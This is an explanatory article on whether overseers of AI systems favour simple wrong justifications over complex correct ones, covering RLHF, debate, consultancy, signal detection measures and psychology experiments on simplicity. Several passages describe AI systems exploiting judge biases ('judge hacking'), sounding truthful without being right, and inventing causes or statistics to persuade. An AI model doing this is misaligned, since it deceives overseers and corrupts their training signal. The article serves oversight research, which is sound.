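# Do human overseers trust simple justifications more than correct complex ones?

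## What the question means and how an answer can be measured

People who supervise AI systems often have to accept or reject answers they cannot check. They rely instead on the justification, meaning the reasons the system gives for its answer, whether or not those reasons produced it. The person or AI model that makes the decision is the overseer, or judge. If judges accept simple, incorrect reasoning more readily than complex, correct reasoning, training an AI system on their verdicts will teach it to give simple, incorrect reasoning.

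Suppose a hospital asks two AI systems whether it can safely send home a pneumonia patient who also has asthma. One recommends discharge, arguing that asthma must lower the risk because pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients in the hospital's records. The other recommends admission and gives a longer argument. Patients with asthma did die less often, but they typically got prompt and aggressive treatment for their lungs. The records omit that treatment, so its benefit looks like a benefit of asthma. A patient who has not had the treatment is in more danger than the records suggest.

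Part of this example is real. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict death from pneumonia, in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that the likely reason was the treatment these patients received. The model was highly accurate on its test data, so its accuracy score did not reveal the problem. A physician would have doubted the pattern at once, knowing that asthma should raise the risk. An overseer without that knowledge can do little more than compare the two justifications.

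### Why overseers rely on justifications

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to oversee. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Others are too hard for a person to perform but easy enough to judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In the hardest tasks, a person may be unable to tell whether even an explained answer is right, because it is too hard to understand without help or its flaw is too subtle. The paper's examples include a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, and an argument of 100 statements, of which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. The judge may be able to check every step of such an argument without being able to grasp the whole, which puts a long correct justification at a disadvantage even if the judge has no preference for simplicity.

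Breaking a hard task into smaller ones helps only up to a point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most proposals for doing so assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. Some parts will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much weight a given experiment deserves, and the judge will still have to rely on the justifications given for them.

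### How a verdict becomes a training signal

A mistaken verdict on one patient harms only that patient, but mistaken verdicts do wider damage when developers use them to train the system, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A human overseer watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second model, the reward predictor, learned to give clips scores that explained the human's choices. The system then trained to maximise the predicted score, and its new behaviour supplied clips for further comparisons.

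For two text answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the predictor's assumption about the overseer comes to this:

P(overseer prefers A to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

The predictor adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If overseers preferred the discharge argument in 70 of 100 comparisons with the admission argument, the best fit would score the discharge argument higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training would push the system towards similar arguments. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random. Random errors favour neither side, and the formula does not account for errors that consistently favour one. If overseers consistently favoured simple justifications, the predictor would therefore learn that preference as if simplicity were part of what makes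 an answer good.

Language models go through the same process in three steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. Lambert warns that this optimisation can go too far, because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where developers can check the output with a program or a reference answer. Persuasive justifications are therefore mainly a problem in the remaining tasks, where the only check is someone's opinion.

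The judge may be another AI model. Developers use AI feedback because human labels are expensive, but machine labels can be brittle or exploitable, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes. Either kind of judge carries the danger that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*: if the judge cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for a system learning to exploit a judge's biases in this way.

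### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one criticises the other's, before a judge. In the original version by Irving and colleagues, both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this line of dispute. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Since the judge's approval decides which system gets the reward, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in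 AI Debate?* (2019) examines when the most convincing answer is also the most accurate one.

Consultancy is a protocol in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, before a judge who may ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the right answer half the time. They regard it as a worst-case variant of RLHF, because in both a non-expert interacts with a single unreliable expert. However, an ordinary RLHF-trained model may be right much more than half the time, and it isn't instructed to defend wrong answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also uses consultancy to simulate the supervision signal in RLHF. In experiments on debate or consultancy, a person sometimes plays the AI system, as in the main experiments of Michael and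 colleagues.

### Four things that "simple" can mean

Researchers call a justification simple for at least four reasons: it invokes few causes or steps, it takes little effort to read, it has few words, or its vocabulary is plain. People don't distinguish these meanings in ordinary speech, and some researchers don't either. For example, Weld and Bansal report the psychologist Lombrozo's finding that people prefer simple explanations even to more probable ones. They explain "simpler" as containing fewer clauses, which could cover both fewer causes and fewer words.

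The four can come apart even when the point stays the same. Here are three ways of giving the correct reason why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often:

| Wording | Causes or steps | Effort to read | Words | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Treatment intensity confounds the association." | One cause | High for a reader without statistics | 5 | Technical |
| "People with asthma see a doctor early. Early care means stronger treatment. Stronger treatment means fewer deaths. So the care saved them, and the asthma did not." | A chain of three links | Low | 27 | Plain |
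| "The care that the doctors that the patients saw gave saved them." | One cause | High, because of the nested clauses | 12 | Plain |

The middle version would be the most complex of the three if an experimenter counted either causes or words, but most readers would find it the easiest. A judge who chose it might prefer plain words, low effort, or having all the steps spelled out, and we couldn't tell which from that choice alone. The difference also matters for AI training, because a system under pressure to use fewer steps may leave out the one that makes an argument true, whereas it could use plainer words without leaving anything out.

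A justification can be simple in two senses. It is structurally simple if it invokes few causes or steps, and it is easy to process if it takes little mental effort to read and follow, however many causes or steps it has.

Readability formulas can't distinguish between kinds of simplicity. The widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the school grade a reader needs from sentence length and syllable count. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the explanations in its experiments. Real explanations of particular answers scored at grades 9.9 to 11.2. The most complex text by this measure, at grade 16.7, was an all-purpose filler that mentioned careful examination and key visual elements but gave no reasons for anything.

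### The four cells and the direct test

Simplicity and correctness together give four kinds of justification. The asthma case can fill all of them:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Asthma is a lung disease, so pneumonia is more dangerous for this patient. Admit. | Patients with asthma died less often. Discharge. |
| **Complex** | They died less often because they got early, aggressive treatment, which the records omit and this patient has not had. Admit. | They died less often even after adjustment for age, sex and severity of pneumonia, and the pattern holds in every ward and every year, so asthma protects. Discharge. |

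The long wrong argument has the same flaw as the short one because none of its adjustments addresses the treatment, but it looks much more thorough.

The direct test of the question is whether judges accept wrong, simple justifications more often than right, complex ones. A general liking for simplicity is not enough to produce that result. Take an invented judge who accepts 90% of the right and simple justifications, 60% of the right and complex, 65% of the wrong and simple, and 35% of the wrong and complex. The wrong, simple ones beat the right, complex ones by five percentage points, and the gap breaks down as follows:

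(65 − 35) − (60 − 35) = 30 − 25 = 5

Simplicity raises the judge's acceptance rate for wrong justifications by 30 percentage points, while correctness raises it for complex justifications by only 25. Because the effect of simplicity is larger, the judge accepts simple wrong justifications more often than complex correct ones. If the judge were better at following complex arguments and accepted 75% of the correct ones, correctness would add 40 points. The judge would then accept complex correct justifications ten points more often than simple wrong ones, even though the judge's preference for simplicity among wrong justifications had not changed.

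An experiment that compares simple with complex justifications without varying whether they are right can measure a preference for simplicity, but not whether that preference outweighs correctness. Comparing right with wrong justifications of similar complexity measures only how well judges tell them apart. The decisive comparison is between simple, wrong justifications and complex, right ones. Both should answer the same question, as in the asthma case, because if the simple ones concern easy-looking questions and the complex ones concern obscure questions, the judge may be reacting to the questions.

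A judge could also make the opposite mistake. A judge impressed by length and jargon would accept the wrong, complex argument about wards and years more often than the right, simple one about lungs. An experimenter who runs only the two cells of the direct test would not detect this mistake.

### Measuring acceptance and discrimination

Suppose a judge sees answers one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Let H be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and let F, the false acceptance rate, be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. F matters most if the concern is that bad answers earn reward. But F can rise because the judge has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or more willing to accept any answer, and the two causes can't be distinguished from F alone. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* draws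 the same distinction for people who mistake false news for true.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the usual way to separate the two. Signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception, assumes that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, in this case of how correct it seems. The judge accepts the answer if the impression is strong enough. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. The two groups form two overlapping bell curves. Two numbers then describe the judge:

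d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative value means the judge leans towards accepting.

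Suppose a hypothetical judge sees 100 right and 100 wrong answers, first without explanations and then with them. Without explanations, the judge accepts 80 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29. The other two rows of the table show different effects that explanations might have.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
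|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% |
| Explanations make the judge readier to accept | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.11 | −0.73 | 66.5% |
| Explanations make right and wrong harder to tell apart | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.29 | 61% |

In the middle row, the judge accepts 17 more wrong answers than before but is no worse at telling right from wrong. Accuracy falls only slightly, because the judge also accepts ten more right answers. The effect on reward is larger, since the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 67% (80 of 120) without explanations to 61% (90 of 147) with them. This judge could undo the harm by being stricter. The judge in the bottom row would need better evidence or more skill, because a stricter standard would throw out right answers along with the wrong ones. Stanislaw and Todorov give a parallel from the courts, where the wording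 of instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing juries were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

Real judges show something close to the pattern in the middle row. Cai and colleagues gave 14 AI models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then the same items with a plausible explanation attached. With ordinary explanations, the models accepted an average of 70.3% of wrong answers, up from 57.6%, and 87.4% of right answers, up from 76.7%. The criterion fell by 0.39 on average, discriminability showed no clear change, and accuracy dropped by less than two points. Cai and colleagues also observe that on a balanced set, a judge who accepts everything scores 50%, the same as one who flips a coin.

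d′ and c are cleanly separated only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which researchers can check with graded ratings but not with plain yes-or-no verdicts. The formulas also fail when a judge accepts every right answer or rejects every wrong one, because z is infinite at 0 and at 1. Researchers then have to move the rates slightly away from those values.

A different problem arises when the judge picks one of two answers, as in the comparisons behind RLHF and in most debates. Such a choice involves no threshold for acceptance, and the share of correct picks is normally a fair measure of discriminability by itself. But this measure assumes that the judge does not favour either option beforehand, and a judge who prefers simple justifications does. For example, a judge might pick the right answer in 90 of 100 pairs when its justification is the simpler of the two, and in 40 of 100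 when it is the more complex. The overall score of 65% hides the fact that the judge chose the simpler justification in 150 of the 200 pairs and did worse than chance when the right answer had the more complex one.

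## Experiments on choosing between a simple and a complex explanation

Psychologists have studied the appeal of simplicity by offering people two explanations of the same facts, one with fewer causes, and controlling how probable each is. The best-known experiments are in Lombrozo's *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), which measured simplicity by the number of causes and so concerns structural simplicity. Its most informative cases come close to the direct test, because people had to choose between a simple explanation that was probably wrong and a complex one that was probably right.

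### One disease or two

Participants played a doctor on the planet Zorg. Their patient, an alien called Treda, had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, a Humel infection causes only purple spots, and nothing else causes either. Participants picked the explanation they found most satisfying from a list of single diseases and pairs. The invented names kept them from drawing on medical knowledge about which symptoms tend to occur together.

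In Experiment 1, 96% of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome over the pair of diseases. This was reasonable, because they knew nothing about how common the diseases were. If each disease affects one alien in ten, then one in ten has Tritchet's syndrome but only one in a hundred has both of the others. Of those who chose the single disease, 39% said it seemed more probable and 17% cited its simplicity.

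Experiment 2 told 144 participants how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, 610 had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. If Morad's and Humel strike independently, the share of aliens with both is

(610/750) × (620/750) ≈ 0.67

or about 504 aliens, ten times as many as have Tritchet's syndrome. Even so, 39% of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome.

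Lombrozo ran eight versions with different numbers, each with 18 participants. The table below shows five of these versions. The fourth column gives the share of people who would choose the single disease if choices followed the odds. The fifth adds a preference for simplicity to that calculation, as explained after the table.

| Odds, one disease to two | Aliens with Tritchet's | Aliens expected to have both others | Following the odds | With a 4-to-1 preference | Observed |
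|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 50 | 56 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 50 | 73 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 50 | 100 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 50 | 504 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

Fewer participants chose the single disease as it became less probable. But whenever the odds were against it, participants still chose it far more often than the odds warranted.

### A head start of four to one

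Lombrozo described this pattern with Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. A person starts with prior odds on two explanations and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence. She treated the disease counts as the evidence and asked what prior odds would best account for the choices. The answer was about 4 to 1 in favour of the single disease:

odds of choosing one disease = 4 × odds given by the disease counts

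When the counts favour two diseases by 2 to 1, the rule gives 4 × ½ = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 for the single disease. It therefore predicts that 67% of people will choose the single disease, and 67% did. The rule is less accurate at 1:10, where it predicts 29%. With only 18 people in each version, one person's choice moves the result by almost six percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the preference ran from 2.3 to 6. Lombrozo also estimated how much weight participants gave to the counts, and could not distinguish it from the correct weight. On her account, people used the evidence properly but started with a preference for the simple explanation.

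The calculation treats the share of a group that chooses an explanation as one person's degree of belief. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would choose two diseases whenever that was even slightly more likely. The 39% at 1:10 could therefore reflect a minority who ignored the numbers rather than a mild bias in everyone. Lack of mathematical skill does not seem to be the reason. In a separate problem, 69% of participants correctly calculated the probability of two things both being true, and they were not reliably more likely than the others to choose two diseases.

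In this setting, whether participants preferred the simple explanation depended on how strongly the evidence favored the complex one. Two thirds still preferred the simple explanation when the complex one was twice as probable, but most chose the complex one when it was ten times as probable.

### Seeing the frequencies and being told them

In Experiment 3, participants saw aliens on a screen instead of reading numbers. For each disease they saw 75 aliens, a few at a time for two seconds, with a sign marking those who had it. They chose an explanation and then estimated how common each disease was. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the odds were 1:2, people who had chosen that disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. At 1:10 the estimates were 29% and 10%. That gap could be chance on its own,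 but the pattern was clear when Lombrozo analysed the two versions together. She found no such gap when the simple explanation was the more probable one or nearly so.

In Experiment 4, Lombrozo used the version with odds of 2:3 and removed the need for multiplication by telling one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases, including the 73 with both diseases in the complex explanation. Only 17% of this group chose the simple explanation, compared with 61% in Experiment 2. Another group got the original information but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In that group 46% chose the simple explanation, which was not reliably different from 61%. Asking people to think about probability thus reduced their preference for the simple explanation much less than giving them the number they needed. The whole experiment had only 48 participants, but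 the drop to 17% is too large to put down to chance.

In an earlier experiment, Lagnado had also told participants the probability of having both diseases, and none of them preferred a simple explanation that was less probable. But the participants were 20 computer science graduate students. Each also saw several versions of the problem with different probabilities, which made the purpose easy to guess, whereas Lombrozo showed each person only one version.

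### Which causes count

Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight. He may have insomnia and a poor appetite that arose separately, or he may have depression, which caused both. The depression explanation has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. The other explanation has two causes, both unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, call the total number of causes node simplicity and the number of unexplained causes root simplicity. In Lombrozo's earlier experiments, nothing explained why an alien had a disease, so the two counts were equal and the results could not show which one people care about.

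Pacer and Lombrozo used fictional alien diseases to separate two measures of simplicity, the total number of causes and the number of unexplained causes. In one case, Tritchet's disease caused both symptoms, and Hummel's disease was one possible cause of Tritchet's. Participants could say that the patient had Tritchet's alone or that Hummel's had caused it. Both answers leave one cause unexplained, and 44% of participants chose the longer one, which is about the rate expected by chance. In the other case, the symptoms required both Tritchet's and Morad's disease, and Hummel's could cause the two together. Here 83% said that Hummel's had caused both, although this answer has three causes and the alternative only two. Participants preferred to trace the symptoms to one source rather than minimize the total number of causes.

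This first experiment had only 36 participants after exclusions, but a second with 291 gave the same result. Participants viewed a sample of 120 aliens, each marked with all its diseases, so they could see how often the diseases occurred together. They still chose the single source more often than the sample warranted, as if they had started with odds of about 2.2 to 1 in its favour. Seeing the frequencies in passing evidently reduces this preference less than reading them in a sentence does.

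A long justification can therefore have the appeal of a simple one. For example, the plainly worded account of why asthma patients died less often has three links but only one starting point. An AI system could give a false answer the same appeal by inventing a common source for unrelated facts.

Pacer and Lombrozo also tested whether choosing an explanation distorts memory or poor memory leads to the choice. Some participants estimated the frequencies before choosing an explanation and others afterwards. When the sample did not favour the single source, people who chose it misremembered the sample as more favourable to it if they had chosen first, so the choice itself contributed to the error. An overseer who has accepted a simple, wrong justification may likewise remember the evidence for it as stronger than it was, and so be less likely to notice the mistake later.

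### Number of causes or mental effort

The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* disputes that the number of causes is what matters. In its experiments, mathematical errors led people to favour the complex explanation when they estimated how probable the explanations were before taking the symptoms into account, which is where Lombrozo had located the bias towards simplicity. For instance, someone who averaged the 610 and 620 aliens in Lombrozo's example would conclude that 82% of the population had both diseases, instead of 67%.

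People sometimes favoured the simple explanation when they judged how probable each explanation was given the symptoms. This bias disappeared when the experimenters described the complex explanation more accessibly, and also after participants had seen several similar scenarios, even though the number of causes in each explanation stayed the same. The preprint therefore suggests that people prefer explanations that are easy to process, and that explanations with fewer causes usually happen to be easier.

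This offers another reading of Lombrozo's Experiment 4. Telling participants that 73 aliens have both diseases gives them a missing probability, but it also saves them a multiplication and lets them think about one group of aliens instead of two separate diseases. Lombrozo attributed the drop from 61% to 17% to the removal of uncertainty, though less mental effort would explain it equally well.

Pacer and Lombrozo's results are harder to explain by effort alone. Their popular three-cause answer might have benefited from being easier to read, since it had 20 words to its rival's 23, and the rival began with an awkward denial that Treda had Hummel's disease. But the same denial appeared in the case with a single chain of causes, where people had no clear preference. The common source must therefore have mattered, perhaps because one source is easier to keep in mind than two.

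Another preprint, *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, reports two studies with a total of 766 participants. People relied on simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency. They generally combined it with information about probability, and relying on it was associated with slower and more accurate judgments. This is evidence against the idea that people use simplicity mainly to avoid thinking. The results don't rule out an effect of fluency, which is how easy information feels to take in, and which could sway even people who are trying hard to be right.

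### Why fewer causes might appeal

According to one long-standing account, people use simplicity as a cue to probability. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) tested this in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* by asking 233 people to estimate every quantity in Bayes' rule. Participants rated the single disease as more common among aliens in general than the pair of diseases (33% to 23%) and more likely to produce both symptoms (81% to 66%). Both estimates make the simple explanation more probable, but even after allowing for them, people rated it 27 points higher on a 100-point scale.

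In a second study, 233 other people received the first group's estimates as facts about the planet. Some judged how probable the explanations were and others how satisfying. The remaining preference for simplicity fell from about 28 points to 13 in judgments of probability, but only from 28 to 24 in ratings of satisfaction, a drop that could be due to chance. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a difficult calculation, and also to like simple explanations for some other reason that numbers do not affect. If so, the question an overseer is asked matters, because asking which response is better may lead the overseer to favor the simpler one even when they have the relevant probabilities.

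Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that simplicity is only half the story. Bayes' rule for two explanations, A and B, is

odds of A over B after the evidence = (prior of A ÷ prior of B) × (fit of A ÷ fit of B)

where the fit of an explanation, usually called its likelihood, is the probability of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true. Suppose an aeroplane has crashed. Either the landing system failed, or both the wings and the engine did. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the priors are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, which favours the landing system by 1,000 to 1. Now suppose witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. If a crash with smoke is certain given the double failure but has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 given a failed landing system,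 the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000. The double failure is now ten times as probable. Simple explanations tend to have higher priors, and complex ones tend to fit the facts better.

Johnson and colleagues propose that people who cannot do this calculation use two opposing rules of thumb, called opponent heuristics. They take simplicity as a sign that an explanation has a high prior probability, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. To test this, the researchers described elves with two symptoms and gave no probabilities. Some participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease or two. Their average answer was −2.19 on a scale from −5 (the simple option) to 5 (the complex one). Others judged whether an elf with the single disease or one with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms. They leaned towards the pair, with an average of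 1.41.

The account also predicts that the preference for simplicity should weaken when a disease causes its symptoms only some of the time. If it always causes them, both explanations fit perfectly, so the complex one has no advantage. Johnson and colleagues found that the average preference for the simple explanation fell from 3.81 points when diseases always caused their symptoms to 3.00 when they did so 90% of the time, and to about 2.5 at 80% and 70%, even though they had set the numbers so that both explanations fitted equally well in every version. The preference in Lombrozo's experiments may therefore have been unusually strong, because her diseases always produced their symptoms. Johnson and colleagues also found a stronger preference for simplicity when the causes were physical than when they were social.

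Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found the opposite effect on fit. Their participants thought the single disease more likely to produce both symptoms. In a follow-up study, they reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording. If every disease produces each of its symptoms 70% of the time, two separate diseases will produce both symptoms 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. A single disease will do so 70% of the time if its symptoms always appear together, but 49% of the time if they appear independently. The scenarios led people to make different assumptions about whether the symptoms appear together, and their answers shifted in the direction that probability theory requires. People therefore probably do not have a fixed rule linking complexity to good fit.

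Alternatively, the preference for simplicity may have little to do with explanation itself. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* summarises seven preregistered experiments by Sehl, Friedman and Denison, with 2,820 participants. Participants learned of a simple and a complex way of producing an outcome, then judged which was more appealing, either as an explanation of why the outcome had happened or as a method for bringing it about. Without statistics, they preferred the simple option for both purposes. When they learned how common or reliable the causes were, the preference often weakened and reversed, again for both. In the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl suggests that using fewer causes "seems both faster and more effective". People may judge explanations much as they judge tools, by how efficiently they do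 a job. Pacer and Lombrozo make a similar suggestion. They found that the preference for a single cause grew when that cause reliably produced its effects, and they suggest that knowing about such a cause helps people predict events and intervene in them.

Part of the bias may also be an error of reasoning. In three studies with 982 participants, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's *Inside Ockham's Razor* tested whether people forget to consider absent causes. One scenario concerned an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, while worn gears would cause one and a winding malfunction the other. If each of these three problems occurs independently in 80% of such clocks, the chance that a clock has misplaced spring-plugs and neither of the other problems is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The chance that it has the other two problems but not misplaced spring-plugs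 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. The complex explanation is four times as probable because it requires one common problem to be absent, while the simple one requires two to be absent.

Participants favoured the simple explanation more than these figures justify, even though both options stated which problems were absent. The bias was smaller when the scenario made the absences matter, for example by describing an absence as having its own effects. Participants could also have overlooked absent diseases in Lombrozo's most extreme case. If "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" means that Treda has no other disease, fewer than two of the 750 aliens would fit that description, compared with about 471 who would have only the other two diseases. Lombrozo also counted aliens with additional diseases, which gave less extreme odds of 1 to 10 and made her test more conservative.

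### From alien doctors to overseers

In an invented case, experimenters can calculate which explanation is more probable. Both explanations answer the same question, and participants all have the same information and can't rely on prior knowledge. Experimenters can therefore show that people chose the simple explanation against the evidence, which is difficult to show with real medical or scientific disputes.

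These experiments gave participants a simpler task than overseeing an AI system. Participants diagnosing an alien had all the relevant facts on one page and could find the right answer with some multiplication, without trusting anyone. An overseer often can't do such a calculation and must judge reasons written by the AI system. Nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade the participants of a wrong answer. The explanations also differed by only one or two causes, whereas a complex justification from an AI system may contain dozens of steps. If each step had a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a ten-step argument would have only about a 60% chance of being sound. Some suspicion of long arguments is therefore reasonable, but these experiments don't show how much would be excessive.

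The unfamiliar setting may exaggerate the bias. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a preprint with 1,312 participants, found that labelling an explanation "simplest" could lead people to choose it even when it was less probable. The labels "most complex" and "most unifying" did not consistently do this. The "simplest" label had less effect when the explanations were more familiar and less mathematical. Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, found an unjustified preference for simplicity only when they drew attention to it. An expert judging everyday cases in her own field may therefore be less susceptible than the alien doctors. But the hardest tasks to oversee are often abstract, mathematical and new to the overseer, and an AI system can call its own answer simple.

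The experiments may also understate the bias. Participants chose from a list that included the complex explanation, but Lombrozo suspects that simplicity matters more when people have to think of the possibilities themselves, because they may never consider that two known causes could have acted together. An overseer who sees only one simple justification also has to think of the alternatives. Pacer and Lombrozo excluded roughly half of the people they recruited for each experiment because they failed questions about the text, so the figures describe people who had read the scenario carefully. However, some researchers find that people prefer complex explanations for everyday questions, so the alien cases do not establish a general human preference for simplicity.

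### Stating the probabilities and rewording the complex option

The experiments support two remedies. One is to tell the overseer the probability of each complete explanation. It is not enough to give the frequency of each cause and leave the overseer to combine them, to show examples in passing, or to ask which explanation is more likely without supplying the numbers. In the asthma case, the overseer would need to know how often patients with asthma die when they don't get early, aggressive treatment. That figure should come from someone other than the AI system being judged, since the system could invent statistics as well as reasons. For many questions no such figure exists, so the remedy is limited to areas with good records.

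The other remedy is to reword the complex explanation so that it is easier to understand, while keeping all of its causes. This can help when nobody knows the probabilities, and it fits the finding that a change of wording eliminated the bias. Practice with similar cases also eliminated it, so training overseers on worked examples may help too, at least if their later cases resemble the examples.

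Clearer wording, unlike stated probabilities, makes any complex explanation easier to accept, including a wrong one. Experiments on clearer wording should therefore measure both how often people accept complex explanations and how well they tell correct ones from wrong ones.

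## Rating studies in which longer or more technical explanations win

In the alien-disease experiments, participants chose between rival diagnoses. In other studies, people rate how good or satisfying a single explanation is, and in some of them they give higher ratings to explanations with more causes, more words or more technical vocabulary. An overseer with this preference could trust a longer or more technical justification over a correct simple one, which is the opposite of the mistake in the direct test.

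### Real explanations with more causes

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) review the evidence on both sides in *Explainable agency*. Part of the evidence for complexity comes from Zemla and colleagues (2017), who collected ratings of 24 explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for easy explanations of difficult subjects. They used three answers to each of eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy. Each of 235 participants read one answer, rated whether it was a "good explanation" on a seven-point scale, and then rated it on 20 other attributes.

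Explanations that people rated as more complex also tended to get higher ratings for quality. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Quality also rose with the number of words (0.60) and the number of root causes (0.64). The researchers diagrammed each answer's causal claims and counted a cause as a root cause if nothing else in the answer explained it. Pacer and Lombrozo's participants had preferred explanations with fewer root causes. The average number of steps from a root cause to the outcome was almost unrelated to quality (0.08), so people seem to have liked additional causes rather than longer chains. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which measures reading difficulty, did not reliably predict quality, so difficult wording did not explain the result.

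Correlations across 24 texts are imprecise. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.49 runs from about 0.1 to 0.75, and the correlation was not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of attributes tested. Good explanations may also differ from bad ones in several ways, because someone who knows a subject well may write more, name more causes and be right. When Zemla and colleagues controlled for how articulate each answer seemed, neither length nor the number of root causes significantly predicted quality.

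A second experiment, with 90 participants, dealt with some of these problems. The researchers wrote two explanations with different causes for each of six facts, then combined them into a third. One fact was that China's population kept growing despite the one-child policy. The first explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt, and the second was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. For all six facts, the combined explanation scored higher than the other two did on average, although its lead over the better of the two was statistically clear for only three. It never scored worse, even when it contained more causes than participants had said beforehand a good answer needed.

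The joined explanations were also about twice as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding causes from the effect of adding words. Preferring two correct explanations to one also isn't necessarily a mistake. But adding causes raised the rating even when one of them was false. One explanation of China's growth cited a falling death rate, when the rate had risen slightly.

Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Suppose each of two causes would produce an outcome 60% of the time by itself. If they work independently, the two together will produce it 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of the time. But if each cause had only an 80% chance of being present, the chance that both were present is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. As in the aeroplane crash example, the second cause improves the explanation's fit but lowers its prior probability, and readers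 who assume every stated cause was present will notice only the better fit.

The number of causes people want may also depend on the event. Blom and colleagues describe experiments in which Lim and Oppenheimer gave participants one or three relevant details about an event. More complex explanations were more satisfying in both cases, but satisfaction rose faster with complexity when participants had three details. Lim and Oppenheimer call this complexity matching, meaning that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains. An overseer with this expectation may distrust a short, correct answer to a question that looks complicated.

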